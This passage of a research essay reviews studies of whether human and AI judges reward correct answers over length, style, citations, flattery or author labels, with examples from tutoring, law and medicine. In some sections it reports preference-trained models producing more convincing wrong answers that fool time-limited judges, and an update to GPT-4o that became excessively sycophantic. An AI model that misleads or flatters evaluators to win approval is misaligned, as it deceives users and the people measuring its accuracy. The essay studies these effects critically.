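The re-examination badly weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models more misleading without making them more accurate. It weakens the findings about the judges less. However artificial the training was, it produced more persuasive wrong answers, and judges with the passage in front of them approved more of those answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

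### Newer comparisons

The 2026 results are less dramatic, partly because the study was small. For *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) recruited nine people at a university to compare AI answers to ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. The judges knew which meaning the asker had in mind. They rated the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%.

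The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 82%, so the true rate could be only a little above chance or more than 80%. The correctness scores came from an AI judge that compared each answer with a reference answer and gave some credit for depth, so some of the 16 disagreements may be the judge's mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the comparison to test whether the AI judge could be trusted, using people's choices as the standard.

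In another part of the study, people who could not see the reference answer judged whether an answer would have satisfied them. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers that a simulated user had rejected. More than half of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the asker had meant, even though the judges had been shown that meaning.

People chose the correct answer less often when the other answer was more attractive. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 blind votes from people who had submitted their own data for two AI systems to analyse. In 37 comparisons, AI judges rated one report as more correct and the other as having better charts. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of them, or 40.5%. With so few comparisons, the true figure could plausibly lie between 26% and 57%, which is consistent with indifference to correctness but not with a strong preference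 for it. AI judges chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, but this is partly to be expected because AI judges had also decided which report was more correct.

The results differ when judges have an answer key. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) had science and engineering graduates compare 1,500 pairs of responses blind. The judges saw the reference answer and were told to put correctness first. Their verdicts matched an automatic check of correctness 94.9% of the time. This task was closer to marking than to choosing the answer they liked, but the result suggests that people have little trouble rewarding correctness once they know what is correct.

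### Readers who cannot check

Readers who do not know the answer have little to judge by except surface features. They may still catch a mistake if the reply contradicts itself or something they already know.

Wen and colleagues describe how even these warning signs can disappear. Before training, the models' wrong arguments were often easy to recognize. In one, the model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. Better writing removes the errors an uninformed reader could see but leaves those only an informed reader would notice, so if newer answers seem to contain fewer mistakes, that is weak evidence that they do.

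In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar et al., 2024), lay people read medical answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were just as willing to act on them. They rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures. Accuracy may therefore have affected their ratings a little, but not enough for them to rate the inaccurate answers below the doctors'.

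*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which sources to believe. Participants answered hard two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

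When participants learned the true answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, which was not a significant difference. Arguing for the truth made the chatbot more persuasive only when participants had started out very confident in their own answer.

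Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback is rare in ordinary life. A student who accepts a wrong explanation in October may lose a mark for it in January and never connect the two. Trusting chatbots less is a poor substitute for checking their answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong but more accurate when it was right, because trust moved them towards its answer in both cases.

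Users' objections in real conversations seem to depend only weakly on correctness. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that users pushed back against 24% of an assistant's incorrect challenges to their views and 19% of its correct ones. When the assistant agreed with them, the figures were 12% and 7%. Whether the assistant challenged users therefore made more difference than whether it was correct. However, this result depends on which AI judge decides what is correct. With a different judge's labels on 150 of the challenges, users pushed back against 27% of the incorrect ones and 14% of the correct ones.

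Students might miss a nontrivial number of errors in AI tutoring. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of AI feedback to 70 students on a mock statistics exam. About 7% contained errors, although the instructors had given the model the correct answers. Many of the errors were single-word slips, but some were wrong explanations of statistical concepts that a student would probably not notice. If a student gave one of those explanations a thumbs up, the rating would be sincere, but the instructor could not learn about the error from it.

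### Does expertise or time help?

An expert can sometimes check an answer from memory. A contracts professor who teaches revocation every year should recognise a misstatement of the rule in the roughly 45 seconds that each choice took in the law study. A programmer who meets an unfamiliar function can't rely on memory, but can run the code if there is time.

Time clearly mattered in the reading task set by Wen and colleagues. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but the judges had only three. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the questions were not too hard for ordinary readers.

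Even with more time and better tools, programmers missed many errors. Kabir and colleagues' participants had about four minutes per question and missed 39% of the wrong answers. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it, though with twelve participants they could have detected only a strong one. The student programmers had ten minutes per program and approved 30% of the wrong ones even before the model's training. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, compared with about 34 in the official check, and their tests were simple ones that covered the places where errors were least likely.

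The miss rate was 30% with ten minutes, 39% with four and at least 41% with three, but the tasks, people and models also differed, so these figures don't show that time made the difference. None of these studies gave similar judges the same answers under different time limits, or compared experts with novices on the same answers. One could repeat the law study with a wrong rule in some of the answers, giving half the professors 45 seconds and the other half ten minutes with the casebook.

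### How errors can double while the win rate stays at 75%

Suppose judges compare an AI tutor with a teacher on 100 questions, and the teacher is always right. The AI is wrong on 10, and judges notice half of those errors and choose the teacher each time. On the other 95 questions, they judge by clarity, thoroughness and style, and choose the AI 79% of the time, so the AI wins about 75% of the comparisons.

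The developer then releases a new version that makes twice as many errors.

| | Old version | New version, equally appealing | New version, more appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that judges notice | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| AI's share of votes when judges notice no error | 79% | 79% | 83% |
| AI's win rate | 75% | 71% | 75% |
| Wrong AI answers that win | 4 | 8 | 8 |

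If nothing else changes, doubling the AI's errors lowers its win rate by only four points, a drop that a study with a few hundred votes for each version could easily miss. A slight improvement in style then brings the win rate back to where it was, even though judges now choose twice as many wrong answers.

The win rate can again be 75% without any improvement in style if the new errors are harder to see. If judges notice only a quarter of the 20 errors, they will catch 5, the same number as before. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study changed in roughly this way. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test the judges wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all the judges' tests.

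A developer who watches only the win rate cannot distinguish any of these cases from an unchanged version. Checking even a random sample of 200 answers would probably reveal a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%.

### Questions with no single right answer

Many questions have no answer key. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found that most were about topics such as recipes, cities to visit, feelings, politics or morals. If someone wants an idea for dinner, the recipe they prefer is the better one for them, whatever an expert thinks. Preference may also be the best evidence available on some professional questions. Part of what makes a legal argument good is that other lawyers find it persuasive, so which of two arguments they prefer is evidence of quality, whereas a filing deadline doesn't depend on what lawyers think it is.

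*Search Arena* (2025), a collection of over 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web, treats the preferred response as the one that suits the user better rather than the correct one. In a check of 100 votes, three experts agreed with the users on 68% of the votes that weren't ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so users were evidently not voting at random. The votes don't show whether the other 32% reflect users' mistakes, experts' mistakes or differences in taste.

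Even an answer to an open question usually contains some statements that are true or false. For example, there are many good ways to explain why contract law disfavours punitive damages, but any case an explanation relies on either exists or doesn't. In the 50 conversations, the researchers found 12 responses that made factual claims, and 9 of those responses contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users picked the option with the most errors.

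Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. That preference is good evidence of what the user wanted to read, but not of whether the vaccines are safe. A vote can't settle the factual part of a question, even when the question also involves values.

Researchers can therefore check the factual claims separately, as King and Worthington did for peer reviews, and use preferences for the rest. For an AI tutor, this would mean reporting an error rate next to the win rate. The claims that are easiest to check won't always be the ones that matter most. An explanation can get every fact right and still miss what confused the student, or leave out the strongest opposing argument. Fact-checking each sentence won't reveal these problems, but an experienced teacher may well notice them and prefer the other answer.

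## How far do length, style and agreeableness decide the choice?

In the law study, longer answers won more often, but nobody can tell from the votes alone whether the professors liked the length or the exceptions that came with it. To separate the two, researchers can estimate statistically how much each surface feature contributed to ordinary votes, or they can reword an answer while keeping its content and ask people to choose between the versions.

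The first way uses votes that already exist, but features often occur together in ordinary answers. Someone who knows more about winter will probably write more, use more technical terms and organise the answer better, so a researcher using a formula that counts words may mistake the effect of knowledge for an effect of length. In an experiment, the researcher decides which version gets the extra words, so knowledge can't explain the result if the rewriting leaves the content unchanged.

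### Adjusting the votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for one. Its organisers explained their adjustment in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They started with the Bradley-Terry model and added a style bonus to each contest:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold text

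Here a and b are the two models' strengths, and each style term is A's lead over B on that feature. The lead is proportional, so 40 words against 20 is a big difference and 520 against 500 is almost none. When the models are equally strong, an answer whose lead in length is one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time.

The models were so close together that even this changed the ranking a good deal. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two kept their places.

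The same analysis shows that such estimates depend on what else the formula includes. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. The coefficient for length might shrink in the same way if the formula included completeness, which nobody had measured. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may be related in ways its method can't account for.

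In 2025 the site extended the adjustment to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to label the tone of each answer. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped in the rankings, and the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

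### Citations that support nothing

Citations are a harder case, because they are supposed to be evidence. In *Search Arena*, users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline also opened the cited pages and checked whether they supported the text. Most users presumably never opened the links, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the text had no measurable effect.

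Similarly, in *OmniScientist* (2025), literature reviews with more citations scored higher even if they discussed the references only briefly, and they often beat reviews that cited fewer but better-chosen works.

Researchers voting on answers to scientific questions seem harder to impress with irrelevant citations. *SciArena* (2025) collected its first votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two publications and an hour's training in the task. The coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones. These voters had more reason to check citations and were better able to notice when a paper they knew did not support the answer.

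But two analyses disagree about the effect of the *number* of citations. *SciArena* reports a slight preference for more of them (0.039). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons with a formula that also included the variety of the sources and the amount of content that the two answers did not share. They estimate that one standard deviation more citations *lowers* an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while more varied sources raise it by 1.8. The effect of length also changed, from clearly positive to slightly negative and not significant. The two analyses could both be correct, because they hold different things constant. I would not put much weight on any single coefficient of this kind, including the ones from the law study.

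In August 2025 the voting site LMArena returned its search leaderboard to scores not adjusted for style because, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

### Changing the wording on purpose

In a stronger test, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, vaguer or more sycophantic (flattering the user or agreeing with their opinion). It used 100 questions for each of these five features. For example, the sycophantic answer to a question about the benefits of exercise begins by congratulating the user on an insightful question.

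When a model rewrites an answer to add a feature, it may also tidy the grammar or change the rhythm. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the altered answer again to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other, not with the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would appear in both.

Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Online workers judged the pairs for four of the features, and three of the researchers judged those for vagueness, where the questions were technical. The table shows how often the version with more of the feature won, first by majority vote of the people and then with four reward models, which take the place of human judges during preference training.

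| Feature added | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat lower |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | much lower than the reward models | about 61% |

People strongly preferred structure but usually rejected padding and jargon. This contradicts the simplest reading of the Arena votes, in which longer answers do better. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people chose it only about a fifth of the time. Presumably the jargon in ordinary answers came with expertise that people wanted, and the jargon added in the experiment did not.

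In the paper's own example of a longer answer, the rewriting changed more than length. The padded version adds the claims that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. Most people still preferred the shorter answers.

In JudgmentBench, by contrast, lawyers' preferences shifted towards the weaker answers after Claude lengthened them. People may reward length that seems to add something and dislike length that doesn't, which would reconcile the two results, but this is only a guess because the tasks and judges were so different. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), planted flaws in AI answers and found that judges were more forgiving of factual errors than of answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

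### Flattery aimed at somebody else

AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, but they also differed on sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An AI judge could therefore rate a flattering tutor much higher than people would.

I don't think the even split shows that people are immune to flattery, because the workers were reading praise for somebody else's opinions. The researchers generated the opinionated questions for this test, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy. A student might react differently to being told that her own essay is insightful.

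The workers also agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance. The paper scores a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75%. The workers averaged 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. They showed no shared view of which flattering answers were better, so their majority vote is a poor standard for deciding whether an AI judge got a particular pair wrong. The overall shares are more trustworthy. With 85 usable pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about 11 points, so the AI judges' preference was clearly stronger.

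### Preferred, but not mistaken for human

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with human ones from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question site Zhihu. One hundred university students judged 134 pairs, choosing which answer looked more human and which they would rather like or endorse. The majority judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of the pairs, yet preferred it in 60.4%.

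Nobody told the students which answers came from an AI, but they could usually tell from the wording, so a comparison designed to be blind can hardly be blind in practice. The students still preferred the AI's answers, although the questions about preference and authorship were on the same page and one may have influenced the other. The margin of error puts the 60.4% figure between 52% and 68%. The human answers were forum posts, which seem to have included unpopular ones.

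Most of the study is about what real users reward. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions and ranked each answer by votes only against other answers to the same question. For a sample of 900 questions, they had an AI score the answers on logic (claims, evidence and reasoning), affect (emotion and values) and expression (framing and memorable phrasing). They also asked AI models to write answers aimed at different levels of popularity.

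To make an answer more popular, the models added explicit reasoning. In DeepSeek's answers, logic had a correlation of around 0.6 with intended popularity. Among real answers, actual popularity had a slightly negative correlation with logic and a correlation of about 0.2 with expression. Four AI judges picked the most popular of four real answers only 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

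Forum votes don't measure quality either. They depend on who posted first, how many followers the author has and which answers the site displays, and a joke can easily get more votes than a good explanation. Still, the comparison suggests that the format matters. People may reward a memorable line when scrolling through a forum but look for the more complete answer when asked to compare two side by side. The study can't confirm this because the students and the forum users were different people.

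Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the AI answers to cut over-explanation. The rewritten answers won 67.4% of their comparisons with real answers, up from 60.4% for the original AI answers. The increase could be due to chance, but cutting the extra explanation evidently did not remove the AI's lead.

### One of the two authors has trained for the test

Preference training makes surface features a bigger problem in comparisons between AI and people than in comparisons between two people. Developers have adjusted most current chatbots using large numbers of choices like those later used to test them, whereas the human writers they are compared with have had no such training.

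This can break a connection between style and quality that judges reasonably rely on. A teacher who writes a long, orderly answer often knows the subject and has taken some trouble. A trained model can produce one whether or not the content is right. A feature that is a fair clue to quality among human answers may therefore be a poor one when human answers are compared with AI answers.

Training can also push a style further than people want if the reward model favors that style more than they do. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose jargon more than twice as often as people did. Further training on examples in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled answer is ranked lower can partly correct this. It reduced the models' preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for length from 60.1% to 45.2%.

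In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Its routine evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released it.

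That episode is more relevant to tutoring than the even split in the controlled experiment, because these users were rating replies addressed to them. It also shows that an average preference can fail to reflect a fault that a few experienced people notice.

### Choosing the version that voters like

Developers can also raise their leaderboard scores without further training by testing many versions and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had done this on Chatbot Arena, and that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. They also found that companies with closed models received far more of the site's data, which those companies could use to fit their models to its users' preferences.

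If a company enters 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. On the site's scale, a 20-point lead predicts a 53% win rate, even against an equally good opponent. If the versions differ in tone or length, the company will also tend to pick the style voters like most.

The version of Llama 4 that did so well on the site was not the one that Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted in Willison (2025), the site described the version it had ranked as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The programmer Simon Willison had already been suspicious of the rankings because the model he preferred for daily work rarely reached the top ten.

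The site has changed since then. LMArena says that from September 2025 it marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people had voted on the public version. In May 2026 it began correcting for two biases in a new source of votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Since June 2026, Arena has also run a leaderboard for AI agents that counts what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. Measures based on behaviour have their own validity problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that one measure originally gave models credit for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena changed the measure in September.

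An AI's wins still count for something after preference training, because the training can teach a model to be clearer and more complete. Human authors have had some similar training, since teachers watch students' faces and read course evaluations. Researchers could measure the training's effect by comparing the same human answers with one AI model's answers from before and after preference training, and checking both sets of AI answers for errors. If the win rate rose while accuracy and students' later results stayed the same, the gain probably came from style. Researchers could also give the human answers the same polish, as King and Worthington did with peer reviews.

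### When style helps the learner

Style is often part of good teaching. Numbered steps can help a beginner follow a proof, and a student who has just failed a quiz may need encouragement before another explanation can help. The choices in the rewriting experiment favored structure and went against padding and jargon, roughly as a good editor's would. Adjusting a tutor's score for structure may therefore remove credit the tutor has earned.

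Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the claim being tested, as with the campfire answer's friendliness. So a useful test has to start from a stated claim, for example that an AI tutor's explanations help twelve-year-olds understand the seasons.

Researchers could then write two versions of the explanation, one in numbered steps and one in plain paragraphs, and have an astronomer confirm that both make the same statements. Some children would choose between the versions. Others would read one, assigned at random, and later explain why January is cold in Europe even though the Earth is then nearest to the Sun. If most children choose the numbered steps, and those who read them also give better explanations, the steps are useful and should stay in the comparison. If most choose the steps but those who read them explain no better, researchers should put the teacher's answers in numbered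 steps too before comparing them with the AI's.

Another useful test would be to add the steps to the wrong explanation, the one with the campfire. Suppose that when both explanations are written in paragraphs, 70% of readers accept the correct one and 50% accept the wrong one. If adding steps changes those figures to 80% and 40%, the steps help readers see the reasoning, including where it fails. If it changes them to 80% and 60%, the steps make both explanations more convincing, and a preference for steps is weak evidence of quality.

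Encouragement needs a different measure, because its benefit may be that a student tries the next problem or returns the following week. Researchers can check more quickly whether praise is informative by giving the tutor correct and incorrect student answers and counting how often it praises each kind. If it calls both kinds insightful equally often, its praise doesn't tell students whether their answers are correct, even if they like hearing it. A tutor can encourage and inform at once, for example by saying "you're right about the tilt, but think again about the distance."

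## Does knowing who wrote an answer change its rating?

Even accurate praise may do little for a student who thinks a machine gives everyone the same praise. In 2009 Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith told some students that an instructor had written the feedback on their essays, and others that a computer had. The label had little effect on the students' performance. But *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) describes a follow-up in which some students who believed the feedback came from a computer discounted its praise because they assumed everybody got the same.

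If believing that a compliment came from a particular author can change how people take it, such beliefs may also change how they rate a whole answer. Blind ratings would then differ from ratings by people who know the source.

### Separating the label from the text

In an open comparison, judges know which answer is a teacher's and which is an AI's, so a preference for the teacher's answer could come from the text or from the label. To isolate the label's effect, researchers show everyone the same text but randomly credit it to a teacher for some readers and to an AI for others. Any difference in ratings beyond chance must then come from the label.

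The fullest version of this design shows both texts under both labels. Suppose students give these average scores out of 10:

| | Credited to the AI | Credited to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Text by the AI | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Text by the teacher | 6.4 | 7.0 |

Students rate the AI's text 0.6 higher than the teacher's when both carry the same label, and they rate either text 0.6 higher when it carries the teacher's name. An open comparison uses only the two cells with true labels, both 7.0, so it would show a tie. Students prefer the AI's text, but the AI label lowers its score by the same amount.

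### Students who learned the source

In *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), 472 students each rated two sets of feedback on their own work, one from a person and one from an AI, before and after learning the true source of each. Once they knew, they rated the AI feedback lower and their preferences shifted towards the human feedback. The pattern was similar across academic levels, genders and fields of study.

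The team had presented an earlier version in 2024, based on more than 450 students at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*, co-author Tanja Käser says that students saw no difference in quality or friendliness until they knew the source. Once they knew, they either lowered the AI's score or raised the human's. Glessmer (2025) writes in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026) on "Who Gives Feedback Matters"* that the AI's feedback also came to seem less genuine.

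The feedback stayed the same, so its quality can't explain the change in ratings. But people may also change a rating because they have read the feedback twice, or because they learn from the reveal what the researchers are interested in. Assigning labels at random avoids both problems, since each reader gives only one rating, under one label.

Vu and colleagues cite studies with opposite results. In one, by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus, people found a feedback provider more trustworthy when told it was an AI, particularly in its expertise. In another, by Abendschein and colleagues, people rated a supposedly human grader higher on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. These differences did not consistently extend to ratings of the feedback itself, so someone can distrust an author and still find the comments useful.

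### One tutor under two names

Vu and colleagues tested the effect of the label in live tutoring. Twenty-seven students from introductory computer science courses had two text-chat sessions in which they explained in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same experienced instructor answered in both sessions. The instructor followed a protocol with scripted opening phrases and hints that went from vague to specific in a fixed order. To explain why the "AI" replied so slowly, the researchers said they had delayed it to give students time to reflect.

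After each session, the students filled in a questionnaire. The effect size r runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally call 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| What students rated (maximum score) | Median, "human" tutor | Median, "AI" tutor | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for their autonomy (36) | 29 | 27 | 0.34 | 0.079 |
| Their own sense of competence (12) | 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.805 |
| Connection with the tutor (24) | 19 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.038 |
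| Satisfaction and enjoyment (12) | 11 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.048 |

Because they ran four tests, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the differences met that threshold. But a study of 27 people would often miss a moderate effect, so these results don't show that the label left ratings unchanged.

The interviews make the difference in connection more believable. Much of it came from the statement "The tutor cares about me", and eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer genuine care or connection. One objected to the supposed AI typing "haha" because it wasn't really laughing. Whether a tutor cares about you depends on who or what the tutor is, so the label is relevant evidence for that question, and I wouldn't call its effect a bias. It would be a bias if students also thought the same hint explained a loop less well when it was labeled as AI, but Vu and colleagues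 found few consistent differences of that kind.

The label can also change how students write to the tutor. Nine students said they were more sociable with the "human", and eight said they made more direct and specific requests of the "AI". One held back questions to avoid overwhelming the human tutor. Because tutors respond to what students write, these differences can lead to different help even from the same person. The problems also differed between sessions, and nine students said this might explain their ratings.

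For the first ten students, the tutor knew which role they were playing. The team then switched to a single account named "Tutor", which hid the assigned label from the tutor as well. They found no clear change in the tutor's behaviour after the switch, but they never checked whether the students believed the labels. Several students remarked that the human seemed like an AI, and one said that, without being told, "I don't think I'd be able to tell".

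### Being told and believing

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, checked whether people believed the label saying who wrote their feedback, and many did not. In the study, 148 adults worked through an online tutorial on making graphics with code, stopping four times for feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from the same prompt template, adapting it to each person's code. One group received it within five seconds, labelled as AI. A second group saw the same label but waited 60 seconds. A third also waited 60 seconds but was told that a human teaching assistant had written it.

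Of the two AI groups, the one that waited wrote more complex programs (by 0.55 standard deviations, p = 0.008), perhaps because the pause gave them time to think. Human feedback is usually slow and AI feedback instant, so in an open comparison a benefit of the delay could look like an effect of human authorship.

Of the 50 people in the teaching-assistant group, 23 (46%) said afterwards that they did not believe a human had written the feedback, and Morris and Maes excluded them from the main analysis. The remaining 27 rated the feedback 4.44 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.21 in the AI group with the same delay, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.155). They also spent 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 seconds in that AI group. This difference of 0.61 standard deviations narrowly missed the planned significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.013).

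Excluding disbelievers undoes part of the randomisation, because belief wasn't randomly assigned. The disbelievers spent 0.70 standard deviations less time than the AI group. Averaging across the whole teaching-assistant group gives 0.54 × 0.61 − 0.46 × 0.70, or almost zero. So the label alone seems to have had almost no effect on average working time. The calculation is rough, because the spread of times may differ between the groups.

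Morris and Maes suggest that believing in a human reader motivates people and that suspecting deception puts them off. That is plausible, and more of the disbelievers reported skimming the feedback (26%, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups). But people who had already lost interest may have been more likely to say that the feedback was fake, since they were asked after the tutorial. Believers and disbelievers were similar in coding experience, opinion of AI, age and sex, but none of these measures how easily someone gets bored.

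### Patients and doctors

Health studies have used larger samples. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* and two other studies suggest that labels influence lay people's judgments, though often only slightly. In the largest, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 2,280 people read identical medical advice credited to an AI, a physician or both. The results pointed to a bias against AI, even when a physician had supposedly supervised it.

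*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* credited advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The named source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, after allowing for the experiment's other factors, and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought a character in a story should follow it. In a study described in *Patients prefer AI portal messages — until they learn the source* (Medical Economics, 2025), patients preferred AI-written messages to clinicians' but were slightly less satisfied when told that an AI had written them.

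Doctors may react differently. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they thought the advice came from. Perhaps the label matters less to people who can judge the advice themselves than to patients or first-year students, who have little else to judge it by. Testing this would require giving experts and novices the same advice under the same labels.

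Ratings can be similar even when a label affects them. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians gave similar scores to medical answers whether or not they knew the source. But the open and blind stages used different answers, and the blind stage included some written by people. A difference in quality could therefore have cancelled out an effect of the label, as in the invented scores above.

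### When judges guess the author

Judges can still guess who wrote an answer when the author's name is withheld. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated feedback from a language model, an expert or a fellow trainee, and also guessed its source. The table shows the average usefulness score, grouped first by the real source and then by the guessed one.

| | AI | Expert | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
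| By real source | 7.52 | 7.24 | 5.98 |
| By guessed source | 5.87 | 7.91 | 7.00 |

The AI's feedback scored highest, but feedback that trainees thought was the AI's scored lowest. Trainees may have marked feedback down because they thought an AI had written it, or they may have disliked it first and then concluded that an AI wrote it.

The same ambiguity affects a result in *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024). Students who correctly identified the source preferred the human feedback, while those who got it wrong tended to rate the AI's higher, so both groups favoured the feedback they believed was human. According to Glessmer's summary, most students credited the better feedback to the teacher, which suggests that at least some of them judged the quality first and inferred the author from it.

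If judges in a blind study can guess who wrote the answers, researchers can't correct for this by analysing only the judges who guessed wrong. If judges assume that good answers are human, those who mistake the AI's answer for a person's will mostly be those who liked it, so the AI's win rate among them will be too high.

A better check is to have every judge guess the author of each answer after all the ratings are in. Asking earlier would make judges think about authorship while rating. Researchers should require a guess even from judges who feel unsure, because people can do better than chance without realising it. The law professors reported that they could not recognise the AI's answers, but guesses that were right about half the time would have been stronger evidence of this. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study did guess who wrote the answers, and most guesses were right.

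Knowing how often judges recognise the AI's answer isn't enough to work out how much recognition changed the ratings. Suppose judges recognise it in 60% of pairs, and recognising it lowers its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Its overall win rate then falls by 6 points, so a win rate of 75% would have been 81% if no judge had recognised it. Researchers could estimate the 10-point effect by adding randomly assigned author labels to some of the pairs, but only if judges believe the labels. One of Morris and Maes's participants commented that the feedback was "pretty clearly from an AI". Putting a teacher's name on such a text would mainly test how people react to a doubtful claim.

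Researchers can instead make the authors harder to recognise, for instance by rewriting the human answers in the AI's style, as King and Worthington did with peer reviews. This also removes differences in style, so it is better for testing claims about accuracy or completeness than claims about clarity.

### Which rating does a school need?

Blind ratings are suited to testing a claim about the text, such as that an AI's explanation of revocation is better than a professor's. A school choosing a tutor needs ratings from students who know who wrote the answer, because its own students will normally know if their tutor is an AI. In the table of invented scores, the two relevant to the school are those with true labels. The 7.6 for AI text under a teacher's name is useful to a researcher, but the school could get that score only by deceiving students.

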